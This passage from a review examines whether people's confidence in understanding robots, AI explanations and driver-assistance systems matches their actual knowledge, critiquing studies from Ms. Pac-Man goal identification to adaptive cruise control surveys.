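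When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm in advance expected the robot to point to where the ball had been. They assumed that it couldn't see through the curtain, but a robot with suitable sensors could. When the curtain was transparent, 6 of 10 people expected the robot to know that the ball had moved, which is no different from chance. So people didn't simply assume that the robot had human eyesight, because then nearly all of them would have expected it to see through the transparent curtain.

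In another experiment, the curtain was opaque but the containers made distinctive noises. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that all eight people who looked in advance expected the robot to hear where the ball had gone. But they also report that these people looked at the left arm, which by the experiment's logic means they expected the robot not to hear it. One of the two statements must be wrong, so the result is hard to use.

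Across these three conditions, only 31 of 90 people looked at an arm early enough to count. The eye tracker also could not measure how sure they felt. The experiments therefore show that people make wrong or conflicting assumptions about a robot's senses, but not that these assumptions make them feel they understand the robot.

People disagree about how a robot thinks as well as about what it sees. For *Hidden Scarecrows*, Mott and Williams showed 200 people online videos of a robot refusing unethical requests, such as to help someone cheat, and then asked what else they would want to know about the robot. Some people answered as if it had learned from data, and others as if it followed fixed rules or chose from a database of replies.

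A third group realized that it could be either, and one of them wanted to know whether the replies were scripted or came from a language model. These people had seen the same videos as everyone else but noticed that the videos didn't show which it was. Mott and Williams did not count how many people gave each kind of answer or ask them how sure they were, so we can't tell from their study how common such caution is.

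### Practice without correction

Using something every day makes it familiar, and people may mistake that familiarity for knowledge. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which fewer than half of the participants could pick out the real US penny from 15 drawings. Lawson (2006) found that most people's understanding of bicycles was sketchy. Bicycle experts made fewer mistakes but still made some, and people who could see a real bicycle during the test also made some.

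Watching something done may have a similar effect to using it. Zemla and Corral also describe a study in which people became more confident that they could land a plane after watching a video of a pilot doing it, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* links such illusions to the mistaken assumption that if people understand what they can observe, they also understand what underlies it. Someone who has watched R5 turn away from several walls may feel that they know how it does so.

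This would explain why the ward staff's confidence in untaught answers rose with their hours of use. But over those hours the staff also talked with colleagues, answered more questionnaires and had time to forget the tutorial, so the study doesn't show that ease of use was the cause. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same experience of a robot but making its app awkward for one of them. If ease of use makes people feel that they understand, the group with the easier app should feel surer about the robot's sensors without knowing more about them.

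Practice can also produce real knowledge. In *Towards Improving User Expectations of Robots by Leveraging Their Experience*, Balali, Afflerbach and colleagues surveyed people who used everyday apps that add a filter to a face, unlock a phone, translate text or scan a cheque. Most had learned about the apps by using them. The respondents looked at sets of five pictures, chose the ones in which an app might fail, and picked a reason and a remedy for each failure.

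Their average scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.88 out of 1. Three of the five pictures in each set showed no failure, so a person could score 0.6 just by correctly leaving those alone. To average above 0.8, they must have recognized many of the failures too. But they mostly rejected the statement that the apps do not "know" whether a face is there and only look for anything face-like. Their knowledge was useful for taking a better picture, but they did not reliably see that robots might use the same technology.

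These users had an advantage over the nurses, because an app that cannot find a face fails immediately. The user can turn on a light, try again and see whether it works. A wrong belief about a robot may never be tested this way, because it can fit everything a nurse sees, just as the delivery robot's everyday choices fitted several objectives. She corrects her belief only if she sees something that contradicts it.

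Suppose one closed-door alert in fifty comes from a trolley in an open doorway. A nurse who answers twenty alerts has about a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of never getting one of these. Even if she does get one, she may arrive after somebody has moved the trolley, or put the alert down to a fault. Missed falls give even less feedback. The robot sends no alert, so staff learn of the failure only if someone finds the patient and checks what the robot did.

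In Thellman and Ziemke's third experiment, people did get feedback. Five times, they watched the robot either point correctly despite the opaque curtain or wrongly despite the transparent one. Only 26 per cent of their predictions were right the first time, but 64 per cent were right the second time, and the figure then stayed between 69 and 75 per cent. A single surprise seems to have produced most of the improvement.

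It is less clear what people learned. The ball changed sides every time, so in both versions the robot also alternated arms when pointing. After a few rounds, anyone who noticed this could predict what the robot would do without thinking about what it saw. The experiment does show that people can correct their predictions about a robot when events contradict them, which supports the idea that missing feedback preserves errors. But it didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show that missing feedback makes people surer.

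### "I understand" as "well enough for me"

All these explanations assume that people who claim to understand and then fail a test were wrong about how well they understood. They may instead have meant that they understand well enough for their purpose, like a nurse who is thinking only of the alarm button. Zemla and Corral point out the same ambiguity in everyday speech: someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio.

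Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that incompleteness alone cannot make a scientific explanation an illusion, because every explanation is incomplete. Heck recommends that scientists treat their explanations as provisional and use tools that expose errors, such as writing down their plans and predictions in advance. By this standard, the nurse's partial model is fine as long as she treats it as partial.

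Researchers can tell the two interpretations apart by telling people what the question means. If people only meant that they understood "well enough", they should give lower ratings once they know that the researcher means a full explanation, and these ratings should not fall much when they try to give one. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran one experiment without a definition and a second in which they asked people to consider whether they could describe every step and how it caused the next.

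Average ratings for the device that people explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60 without the definition, and from 3.47 to 3.11 with it. The lower starting point with the definition suggests that some people had used a more generous meaning of "understand" without it, although the experiments had different participants. Ratings fell by nearly the same amount in both, so a change of meaning cannot easily explain the fall. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had also learned what each point on the scale meant before they rated anything.

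Questions about specific facts are a better test than questions about overall understanding. The generous reading can explain why a person says they understand a robot "well enough" overall, but it doesn't easily explain why they are sure that a particular movement was part of a patrol. The Florida observers who were sure of wrong interpretations are therefore hard to reconcile with it. The rise in confidence on the ward's untaught questions is weaker evidence against it, because many ratings were near the middle of the scale. The museum visitors' yes-or-no answers are very little evidence against it.

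People's later decisions are also evidence of what they meant when they said they understood a robot. A nurse who meant "well enough for answering alerts" should hesitate when the hospital asks whether the robot can replace her checks at night. She should ask where it doesn't look, or go and see for herself. If she relies on it without doing either, she is confident about a use that she doesn't understand the robot well enough to judge. A researcher could test this by asking nurses to rate their understanding for each purpose separately, then having them make decisions of both kinds.

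### Does explaining or predicting first correct the ratings?

Asking people to explain something before they rate their understanding of it lowers their ratings, as we would expect if people overrate explanations they have never tried to give. Zemla and Corral describe a study in which people who explained how a political policy worked then rated their understanding of it lower, while people who listed reasons for the policy did not. On the ward, a manager would need to ask how the robot finds a fallen patient, because asking why the hospital bought it would probably have no effect.

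But Meyers and colleagues found that explaining one thing can lower people's ratings of how well they understand another. People who tried to explain a zipper also lowered their ratings for helicopters, and in the third experiment, explaining a device could lower ratings for how snow forms. In the second and third experiments, some people copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything, and their ratings fell as well.

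| Average fall in rating, on a 7-point scale | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The thing people explained | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Things they did not explain | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| After copying text | 0.19 | 0.15 |

About half of the fall in ratings in the second experiment would therefore have happened anyway, perhaps because people reconsider when they rate something twice. In the third, ratings of the thing people had explained fell only 0.06 points more than they would have after copying. More people dropped out of the groups that had to explain something, which could have left those groups with more thoughtful participants. Meyers and colleagues doubt this, because the effects were smaller in the experiment where dropout was more uneven.

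A general fall in confidence may reduce overconfidence without helping people identify which of their beliefs are wrong. If Ann lowered all ten of her confidence ratings by 0.24, she would lose her bias but still have no resolution. A nurse who lost confidence in everything after failing to explain the door sensor would also doubt what she knows about the alarm button. Meyers and colleagues did not score people's explanations and compare the scores with their ratings, so their results can't show whether the new ratings were more accurate or just lower.

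Answering questions without learning the results may not be enough to keep confidence from rising either. The ward staff answered the same six questions every week, and their confidence still rose. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* notes that experimental procedures tacitly require users to explain things to themselves, so even a study's comparison group may do this to some degree.

Prediction has an advantage if the person then sees what the robot does. If a nurse writes down what she expects before she tries the trolley in the doorway, a wrong prediction shows her which belief to change. Thellman and Ziemke's results suggest that people would predict better after even one such trial, but the researchers didn't ask whether people's confidence also improved.

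An experiment could settle this by dividing staff into three groups. One would explain how the robot works, the second would predict its actions and see the results, and the third would copy out an unrelated text. All three would answer new questions before and after the task and rate their confidence in each answer. If explaining only makes people more modest, the first group's ratings should fall equally for right and wrong answers. If predicting with feedback corrects people's judgement, the second group should become less sure of its wrong answers while staying sure of its right ones.

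## Do explanations improve understanding or only the feeling of it?

A nurse who wonders about a closed-door alert can press "explain me more" and read how the robot detects doors. The text may improve her understanding or only make her feel that she understands. To tell the difference, researchers have to test people's knowledge and ask how well they think they understand, both with and without the explanation. Most studies leave out one of these four measurements, which limits what they can show.

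### What does Ms. Pac-Man want?

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of explaining what a learned agent is doing. XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning means training a program on rewards. The agents played the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player steers a character around a maze to eat dots and avoid ghosts. When the character eats an energy pill, the ghosts turn blue for a while and she can eat them too.

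The researchers trained one agent for each of four goals. The first earned a point for every dot, and the second earned a point for every energy pill and blue ghost. The third earned half a point for each time step it stayed alive, while the fourth lost half a point for each one, so it learned to die quickly.

They then recruited 100 people online and asked each person 16 questions, four with each type of explanation. Each question presented a situation in the game and an explanation of one agent's behaviour there, and people picked the agent's goal from the list of four. The researchers used the same 20 situations for every agent, so people could not work out the goal from the maze alone. Someone who learned nothing from the explanations would be right 25 per cent of the time.

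| Explanation | What people saw | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The same agent playing on from a similar situation during its training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | A text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Next-action description | A sentence saying what the agent would do next | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The game screen, with the parts that most influenced the next action highlighted | 22.5% |

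The video and the reward forecast both cover a stretch of time, which is probably why they did best. The agents learned to collect rewards over a whole game, and a single move shows little of how they do it. An agent that turns left may be heading for a dot or a pill, or getting away from a ghost. In the video, people could see what it did after the turn.

Even so, almost half of the answers were wrong with the video. People did best on the agent whose goal was pills and ghosts (69 per cent right) and worst on the one whose goal was dots (41 per cent). For the dot-eating agent, they chose "pills and ghosts" slightly more often (46 per cent) than the right answer. An agent that clears the maze of dots will presumably run into pills on the way, so a few seconds of play can look much the same under either goal.

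The reward forecast ranked second mostly because one goal was easy to identify. Only the agent whose goal was to die expected negative rewards, so anyone who noticed a minus sign could pick it out. People identified that goal correctly half the time, and the other three only about 30 per cent of the time.

People who read the next-action description seem to have guessed what an agent would normally want. They answered "survive" 144 times out of 400, so they did fairly well when "survive" was correct (46.5 per cent) and slightly worse than chance on the other goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die, but say this needs more research.

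The saliency map misled people in a more consistent way. For each of the four agents, the most common answer was wrong. A highlighted ghost influenced the agent's move, but the map doesn't show whether the agent was chasing it, fleeing from it or trying to run into it.

### How much a confident answer was worth

After each answer, people rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". The table groups the two lowest ratings together and the two highest together. The last column gives gamma, where 0 means no resolution and 1 is the maximum. The gamma values and the counts were calculated from the percentages that Towers and colleagues published.

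| Explanation | Right when unconfident | Right when neutral | Right when confident | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 14 of 37 (38%) | 45 of 92 (49%) | 154 of 271 (57%) | 0.19 |
| Reward forecast | 31 of 88 (35%) | 43 of 132 (33%) | 66 of 180 (37%) | 0.02 |
| Next-action description | 17 of 51 (33%) | 37 of 129 (29%) | 61 of 220 (28%) | −0.09 |
| Saliency map | 17 of 97 (18%) | 29 of 115 (25%) | 45 of 188 (24%) | 0.08 |
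| All | 79 of 273 (29%) | 154 of 468 (33%) | 326 of 859 (38%) | 0.10 |

People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38 per cent of those were right. The 182 answers they were very confident in were no more accurate, at 37 per cent, which is too low to justify that much confidence.

People's confidence was still slightly related to whether they were right. They gave a confident rating to 58 per cent of their right answers and 51 per cent of their wrong ones, so knowing that someone is confident multiplies the odds that they are right by about 1.14. Some of this small effect comes from differences between the explanations, since people were both more confident and more accurate with the video. Within a single type of explanation, confident answers were right only about 5 percentage points more often than unconfident ones, on average.

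People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy with the video than with the next-action description. With the video, accuracy rose at each step from "unconfident" (31 per cent) to "very confident" (60 per cent), excluding five answers rated "very unconfident", four of which were right. With the next-action description, accuracy stayed close to 29 per cent across the three middle ratings and dropped to 21 per cent for the 48 answers rated "very confident". We would expect this pattern if people can tell when they have identified the goal only if the explanation contains evidence about it.

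People also rated each type of explanation as a whole, including how well it helped them understand the goal. The video averaged 3.56 out of 5 and the next-action description 3.50, although people got nearly twice as many answers right with the video. A designer who relied on these ratings would have picked the best explanation, but would have thought a nearly useless one was almost as good. The reward forecast got the lowest rating, 3.01, despite coming second on accuracy. That low rating may have been reasonable, because the forecast depended so much on the minus sign.

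### Limits of the Ms. Pac-Man study

Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses. Some participants said they were confused by the task or the explanations. Four questions per explanation is very few for judging any one person. The agents sometimes pursued their goals badly, which makes those goals harder to recognize. The survey had no attention checks after its two opening comprehension questions, and people could get one of those wrong and still take part.

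The lack of attention checks may matter more than the researchers suggest. Participants who spent more time tended to be more accurate (r = 0.325). With 100 people, that correlation has a p-value of about 0.001, although the researchers call it weak and write that slower participants were not significantly more accurate. Some of the fast participants may have clicked at random, which would lower accuracy for every explanation and make any link between confidence and knowledge look weaker.

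Nobody answered the questions without an explanation either, so we don't know how confident people would have been after looking at the maze alone. This is not a serious problem for measuring accuracy, because people without an explanation could only guess. The study shows that people who had explanations were overconfident, but they may have been just as overconfident without them. It therefore doesn't establish Towers and colleagues' claim that the explanations caused people to overestimate their ability.

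### Feeling informed by very little

An earlier study measured how people felt before and after they received explanations. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked people to imagine they were lending money privately and showed them a table of 16 loan requests. An AI had predicted how likely each applicant was to default. The explanation shaded each fact about an applicant red if it raised the predicted risk above the average of 32 per cent, and blue if it lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

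The researchers ran the study with 107 people online and with 40 who had a moderator on a video call. Participants repeatedly rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7.

| Rating given after… | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Predicting what the AI would say in eight cases | 4.63 | 4.10 |
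| Seeing how many predictions were right | 3.64 | 3.73 |

People rated their understanding higher after seeing the explanations, but the online group then got only 2.66 of the eight predictions right on average, and the other group 2.85. Guessing would give about 1.9, so the online score is roughly what people would get if they knew one answer and guessed the rest. After seeing their results, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before the explanations.

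The test was perhaps a little harsh. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a 4 meant understanding which facts matter more than others, and a person can know that without being able to predict a risk to within a 20-point band. They also didn't test participants before the explanations, so we can't tell how much people learned from them. But participants seem to have accepted that they had rated themselves too highly, since about two thirds of the online group lowered their rating after seeing the results.

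The illusion of explanatory depth usually shows up when people try to explain something, but in this study it did so only when a moderator was present. Online, writing an explanation barely changed people's ratings of their own understanding. Neither group lowered its ratings after answering the test questions, but both did after finding out how they had done. A hospital that gives its nurses an explanation and a quiz should therefore also give them the answers.

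Some explanations that contain no information still make people feel they understand more. Langer and colleagues found a similar effect when a researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason and 94 per cent agreed if told the researcher was in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93 per cent agreed.

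In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a diet app. Ten people used the app without explanations. Another ten got empty explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten got real ones, which said that the app used age, weight and height to work out figures such as a minimum calorie intake. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with eight who read empty explanations and six who read real ones.

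The difference between two and eight is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), although this was one of several questions. The groups are too small to read anything into the difference between eight and six. Four of the six who agreed after a real explanation agreed strongly, while nobody did after an empty one. The real explanations also gave little detail. Eiband and colleagues did not test what anyone knew, but people cannot have learned how the app works from the empty explanations, because those didn't describe it.

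Empty explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but bogus explanations of an AI's predictions. Those people were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation. Most people have opinions about pop songs, and the participants tended to go with their own. A nurse has no such intuition about how a robot finds a closed door, so she may be less able to notice that an explanation is empty. This is a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways.

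### Reading more into an explanation than it says

A true and informative explanation can still leave people with false beliefs, because they draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people, using four kinds of explanation for programs that predict disease. The first charted how important each measurement was to the program overall, and the second showed how the prediction would change with two of the measurements. The third gave a small change that would reverse the prediction, and the fourth laid out the whole program.

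For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true or false, but not the other. The importance chart, for example, showed whether blood glucose mattered most. It did not show whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk of diabetes, so the right answer there was "cannot infer".

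People were much better at understanding the information the explanations gave than at recognising what they left out. They were right about the stated facts 85 per cent of the time for the chart of two measurements and 68 per cent for the importance chart, compared with about half for the other two explanations. But these two charts were also among the explanations people most often read too much into. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer for four of the eight statements each person judged, but people chose it less than twice on average.

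With all four explanations, people who were right about stated facts were more confident than people who were wrong. For facts left open, people who wrongly thought they knew the answer were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't know, though the difference was significant only for the importance chart and the full program. So a nurse may be able to tell whether she has understood the text in front of her but still be a poor judge of what follows from it.

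The result probably overstates the problem somewhat. Survey questions usually have an answer, so people may be reluctant to say there isn't one. Someone may also tick "true" because they already know that a high body mass index is associated with diabetes. Their answer may be correct about the program even though the chart doesn't show it.

The importance chart has the same flaw as the saliency map in the Ms. Pac-Man study. Both show that something matters but not in which direction, and people assume a direction themselves. Xuan and colleagues recommend that designers state an explanation's limits or add a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out, but they did not test either remedy.

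### Robots whose explanations helped

Two studies found that explanations helped people work out why a robot had failed. In *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models*, Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues used Rosie, a robot that learns games and tasks from spoken instructions. In one scene, a person says that three locations in a line are "captured", and Rosie replies that they are not, because it has learned that an object is "captured" if it is below a red block. Anyone who doesn't know Rosie's definition will have trouble seeing what went wrong.

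Sixty-four people looked at 12 such failures in a simulation, picked the cause of each from a list, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For some failures, they could only ask Rosie questions, such as "What do you see?" or "What is 'matched'?" For others, they could only call up a display of how Rosie labelled the objects and which ones met a definition. They could do both for a third set of failures and neither for a fourth.

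When every term had its ordinary meaning, people found the cause 78 per cent of the time without help. The table shows how they did when a failure involved an unusual term or a hidden definition.

| Help available | Found the cause | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 4 |
| Display | 43.7% | 4 |
| Questions | 53.3% | 5 |
| Questions and display | 55.5% | 5 |

This study has all four measurements. Both knowledge and confidence improved when people could ask questions. Without help, people were already fairly confident while being wrong about 70 per cent of the time, so the explanations mostly gave them better grounds for their confidence and did not create the overconfidence. The display alone made no significant difference, and adding it to the questions seems to have helped very little.

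The evidence in Ramaraj's *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification* is not very strong, because the tests compared average scores for a small number of failures. The paper reports a p-value below 0.01 for its main result, F(3, 6) = 7.39, but that statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. Even with help, people missed the cause almost half the time, and Ramaraj concludes that their mental models were better but still not accurate.

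Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (*Why robots should be technical*, 2020) had 122 people watch videos of someone trying to teach a robot the name of a cup. The robot recognizes objects only by a printed black marker, much like a QR code, and understands only set phrases in a set order. In each of three videos, the person makes one mistake, either turning the marker away from the camera, saying "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", or naming the cup before showing it. Participants then explained in their own words why the robot had failed.

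One group first watched an instruction video about the robot's parts and their limits. A second group saw a live display next to the robot that showed the robot's camera image, an icon for what it was doing, and a speech bubble that turned red when it could not interpret a sentence. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

The group that got both the instruction video and the display explained significantly more failures than each of the other groups (p = 0.004 or less). Across all three failures, neither the video nor the display helped significantly on its own, although the video seems to have helped with the marker. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that the display alone made people worse at explaining some of the failures, but the group that got only the display did not differ significantly from the group that got neither.

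It makes sense that the two worked together, because people who see the bubble turn red after "It is a cup" know that the sentence caused the trouble but not what was wrong with it, while people who have only heard that the robot needs set phrases have to notice the mistake themselves. R5's live display needed no introduction, but its labels were in plain words, and the questions were mostly about what the robot was doing rather than why it had failed.

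In a study by Hindemith and colleagues, people who explained all three of the robot's failures rated the system's ease of use about 15 points higher, out of 100, than people who explained none. They also thought of the robot as less human-like. People's affinity for technology made no difference to how many failures they could explain. The study did not ask people how well they felt they understood the robot, and it can't show whether their knowledge led to their ratings or the reverse.

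### Robots that explain themselves in conversation

Rosie could answer only a limited range of questions. A robot connected to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could answer almost anything a nurse asked, however she phrased it. This could be an advantage, since in Ramaraj and colleagues' study, asking questions helped people more than looking at a display.

But an explanation that always sounds good can mislead. When a nurse asks a language model about a robot's last move, the model writes new text, which may not describe how the robot chose the move. If the model has access to the robot's record of what it sensed and which rule it applied, it can report them. Otherwise, it may give an explanation that only sounds likely, such as "the robot saw that the door was shut." The nurse would find both answers equally easy to read.

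*Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025), a conference poster, reports that interacting with ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of explanatory depth. Earlier experiments found the same effect from searching the internet. The poster is fairly weak evidence and did not study robots, but together with the diet app's empty explanations, it is a reason not to judge a talking robot by whether people say they understood it.

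A better test would give three groups of nurses the same robot and equally fluent answers. The first group's answers would come from the robot's own records, the second group's would come from a language model that could not see those records, and the third group's would be polite but empty. If all three groups felt they understood the robot equally well but only the first could predict its next alert, the feeling would have come from the fluent wording.

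### Which explanations teach people something

People learned most when the explanation supplied the fact they were missing. With Rosie, people could see the blocks but did not know the definition, so being able to ask for it helped, and a better view of the blocks added little. To explain why the cup-naming failed, people needed to know both the robot's rules and what it had registered at that moment, and only the group with both did well. A Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal shows in what it does over several seconds, which people could see in the video but not in a description of one move. The video is a sample of behaviour, so its success also fits the research on teaching by chosen demonstrations.

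People's feeling of understanding depends much less than their actual understanding on whether an explanation supplies the missing fact. The description of the robot's next action was accurate and easy to read, and people rated it nearly as highly as the video. To make people feel they understand, an explanation also seems to need a reason, but the content of that reason apparently matters less than it should.

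Suppose the ward robot's screen says, "I detect doors with a laser scanner and a depth camera." That is true and sounds informative, but it doesn't tell a nurse that a trolley could set off the closed-door alert. She could work that out from a sentence of about the same length, "I report a closed door when I find no path into the room." The designers could also make the possibility explicit by adding, "Something else may be blocking the way."

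None of these experiments was designed to compare explanations that contain the missing fact with equally clear ones that don't, so this account rests on comparing studies with different tasks and participants. It also assumes that designers know what people are missing. They could find out by testing people before writing the explanation rather than waiting for questions, since a nurse who is sure that the robot looks for door handles is unlikely to ask about it.

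## What do drivers and pilots know about the automation they use?

A driver who wrongly believes that the car will brake for a motorcycle has a few seconds to discover the mistake and may injure someone, whereas a nurse who misunderstands the ward robot's door alerts may just walk down a corridor for nothing. Because of this risk, researchers have repeatedly tested drivers on what their cars can do, and often recorded how sure they were of each answer. Other researchers have watched airline pilots deal with automation that behaved unexpectedly.

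### What drivers get wrong

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at the speed its driver has set, and slows it to keep a chosen distance from the vehicle in front. The driver still has to steer and watch the road. AAA's *New Vehicle Technology* (2022), a press release from the American motoring association, lists three false beliefs about ACC: that it steers, that it works in all weather, and that it reacts to stationary objects in the lane, such as traffic cones. ACC can also miss motorcycles, or lose track of the car in front on a bend.

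The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the association's research charity, has funded most of the studies that test this knowledge. The main test in these studies is a list of true-or-false statements, such as "Adjusts the speed to match faster vehicles ahead" (false). Someone who guessed every answer would get about half of them right, so a person who scores 65 per cent may know only 30 per cent of the answers and have guessed the rest.

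The test has one answer key for everybody, although ACC systems differ between cars. If a driver's car does something that most cars cannot do, an answer that is correct for that car may be marked wrong. This probably affects only a few statements.

### Does knowing the limits change how people drive?

*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) compared drivers who knew a lot about ACC with drivers who knew little. The researchers gave 231 people four multiple-choice questions and left out the 91 who got two right. From the rest, they formed a "weak" group of 39 who got at most one right and a "strong" group of 39 who got at least three right.

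To widen the difference, the researchers then showed the weak group only a short list of instructions for switching ACC on and off and setting the speed. The strong group saw diagrams and explanations of what ACC does and where it fails, and got fuller answers to their questions during a 20-minute practice drive in a simulator. Both groups then took a longer test.

| | Strong group | Weak group |
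|---|---|---|
| Right answers about what ACC does | 94% | 79% |
| Right answers about its limits | 92% | 47% |
| Said their knowledge of ACC had improved | 95% | 92% |

Almost everyone in both groups felt they had learned something about the functions and limits of ACC. People in the weak group may well have been right, since only three of them had ever driven a car with ACC. Nobody asked them whether they now knew enough. But a car dealer who asked customers only whether they had learned something could not tell a good introduction from one that left out the limits.

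In the main drive, which lasted about 40 minutes, ACC failed to react to a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a car that had drifted towards the shoulder. Among the drivers who switched ACC off, those in the weak group did so later (p = 0.07) and came closer to the obstacle (p = 0.04). The weak group had five collisions and the strong group three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Drivers with higher test scores also switched ACC off sooner, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.36. The correlation would probably be weaker among drivers in general, because the study left out people with middling knowledge, and comparing only the extremes makes a relationship look stronger.

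The study also can't show how much effect the training had, because the strong group knew more about ACC before they arrived, and 18 of them had already driven with it. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to recruit people who all knew little about ACC and give the full explanation to a randomly chosen half.

### Six months with a new car

Most people learn about adaptive cruise control (ACC) by driving with it. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 37 people who had recently bought their first car with ACC. The owners took a test six times in about six months. Each time, they marked 20 statements true or false, rated their confidence in each answer, and said what ACC would do in three traffic scenes.

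The owners' average score rose from 68.6 to 74.9 per cent, a change that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Their confidence rose significantly, from 70.6 to 84.1 per cent (p < 0.001). Nearly all of the improvement in scores was on questions about ACC's limits, which rose from 57.5 to 65.9 per cent. Owners already knew what ACC does, and scored just under 90 per cent on those questions throughout.

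The 84 corresponds to a rating of about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 means "moderate confidence" and 4 means "high confidence". Subtracting 75 from it would therefore not show how overconfident these owners were.

Carney and colleagues also sorted the owners into four groups by their final scores and confidence.

| Group | Owners | Final score | Final confidence | Change in score | Change in confidence |
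|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, confident | 10 | 90.5% | 93.6% | +15.2 | +19.2 |
| High score, less confident | 8 | 87.5% | 75.0% | +25.0 | +2.8 |
| Low score, confident | 12 | 67.0% | 89.8% | −3.6 | +18.5 |
| Low score, less confident | 7 | 51.6% | 71.1% | −11.2 | +8.9 |

The press release describes the overconfident drivers as a "sub-group", but they were the largest of the four groups, with 12 people. Ten of the 22 confident owners had high scores, compared with 8 of the 15 less confident ones, so an owner's confidence was no reason to think she belonged in a high-scoring group. Confident owners did score somewhat higher on average, at 78 per cent compared with 71 for the others. Most of that difference comes from the seven owners who knew least and were also unsure of their answers.

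Sorting people by their final scores would produce some of the falls in score through regression to the mean, even if their understanding hadn't changed. The rise in confidence across all 37 owners doesn't depend on the sorting, but taking the same test six times may have contributed to it. No comparison group took the tests without driving, so the study can't rule this out.

At the end, 27 of the owners drove the simulator route from the earlier study, and their test scores did not predict how soon they reacted to the obstacles. Carney and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. The sample was probably too small, because a study of 27 people would miss a true correlation of 0.35 more than half the time. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added the drivers from the earlier study, but this also reintroduced the two extreme groups.

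The owners' final scores were well below the 93 per cent average of the earlier strong group. AAA concludes that new owners need training. That may be good advice, but the comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the strong group included only people who had passed a quiz.

### What owners say about themselves

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (2023) surveyed 2,529 American adults about advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). It covered adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane keeping assistance, which steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane. The quarter of people with the highest test scores gave their own knowledge about the same rating as the quarter with the lowest scores did.

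An employer or an insurer could not have used these ratings even to tell the best-informed drivers from the worst-informed.

The survey found the same four combinations of knowledge and confidence as the study of new owners. The people who knew less but were confident used ACC and lane keeping the most. They also tended to rate their driving skill and safety higher than the other groups did, so part of their confidence may have been unrelated to ACC. A survey taken at one time can't show whether using the systems makes people confident or confident people use them more. The study of new owners supports the idea that use makes people confident, since the same people grew more confident over six months.

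For *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 American drivers in August and September 2025. Of these, 2,267 had bought a car with some form of driver assistance in the previous five years. About half of those cars were new and half were used.

| | Bought new | Bought used |
|---|---|---|
| Gave their understanding of ACC the highest rating | 44% | 38% |
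| Right answers about ACC | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Average confidence in those answers | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Seller gave a positive opinion of ACC | 47% | 36% |
| Seller said when ACC may not work as expected | 12% | 6% |

People who had bought new cars rated their understanding of adaptive cruise control (ACC) higher than used-car buyers did, but scored no better on the test. Their dealers were more likely to have praised ACC and had spent more time talking about it, which might make buyers feel well informed. Few dealers in either group had mentioned its limits. The survey can't establish that the sales talk caused the higher ratings, because new-car buyers also differ from used-car buyers in age and income.

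People who chose the highest rating were also agreeing to two things at once, that they understood ACC and how it works, and that they felt confident they could use a similar system in another car. Someone thinking mainly of the second might know how to use the buttons and still fail a test about motorcycles.

Mason and colleagues divided each person's confidence by their percentage of right answers, and the averages came out close to 1. This index can be 1 even when confidence and knowledge differ considerably, because the two percentages have different baselines. A driver who guesses every answer and admits it has a confidence of 0 but a score of about 50 per cent. A driver with 65 per cent on both measures has "moderate confidence" on average, but may know less than a third of the answers and have guessed the rest.

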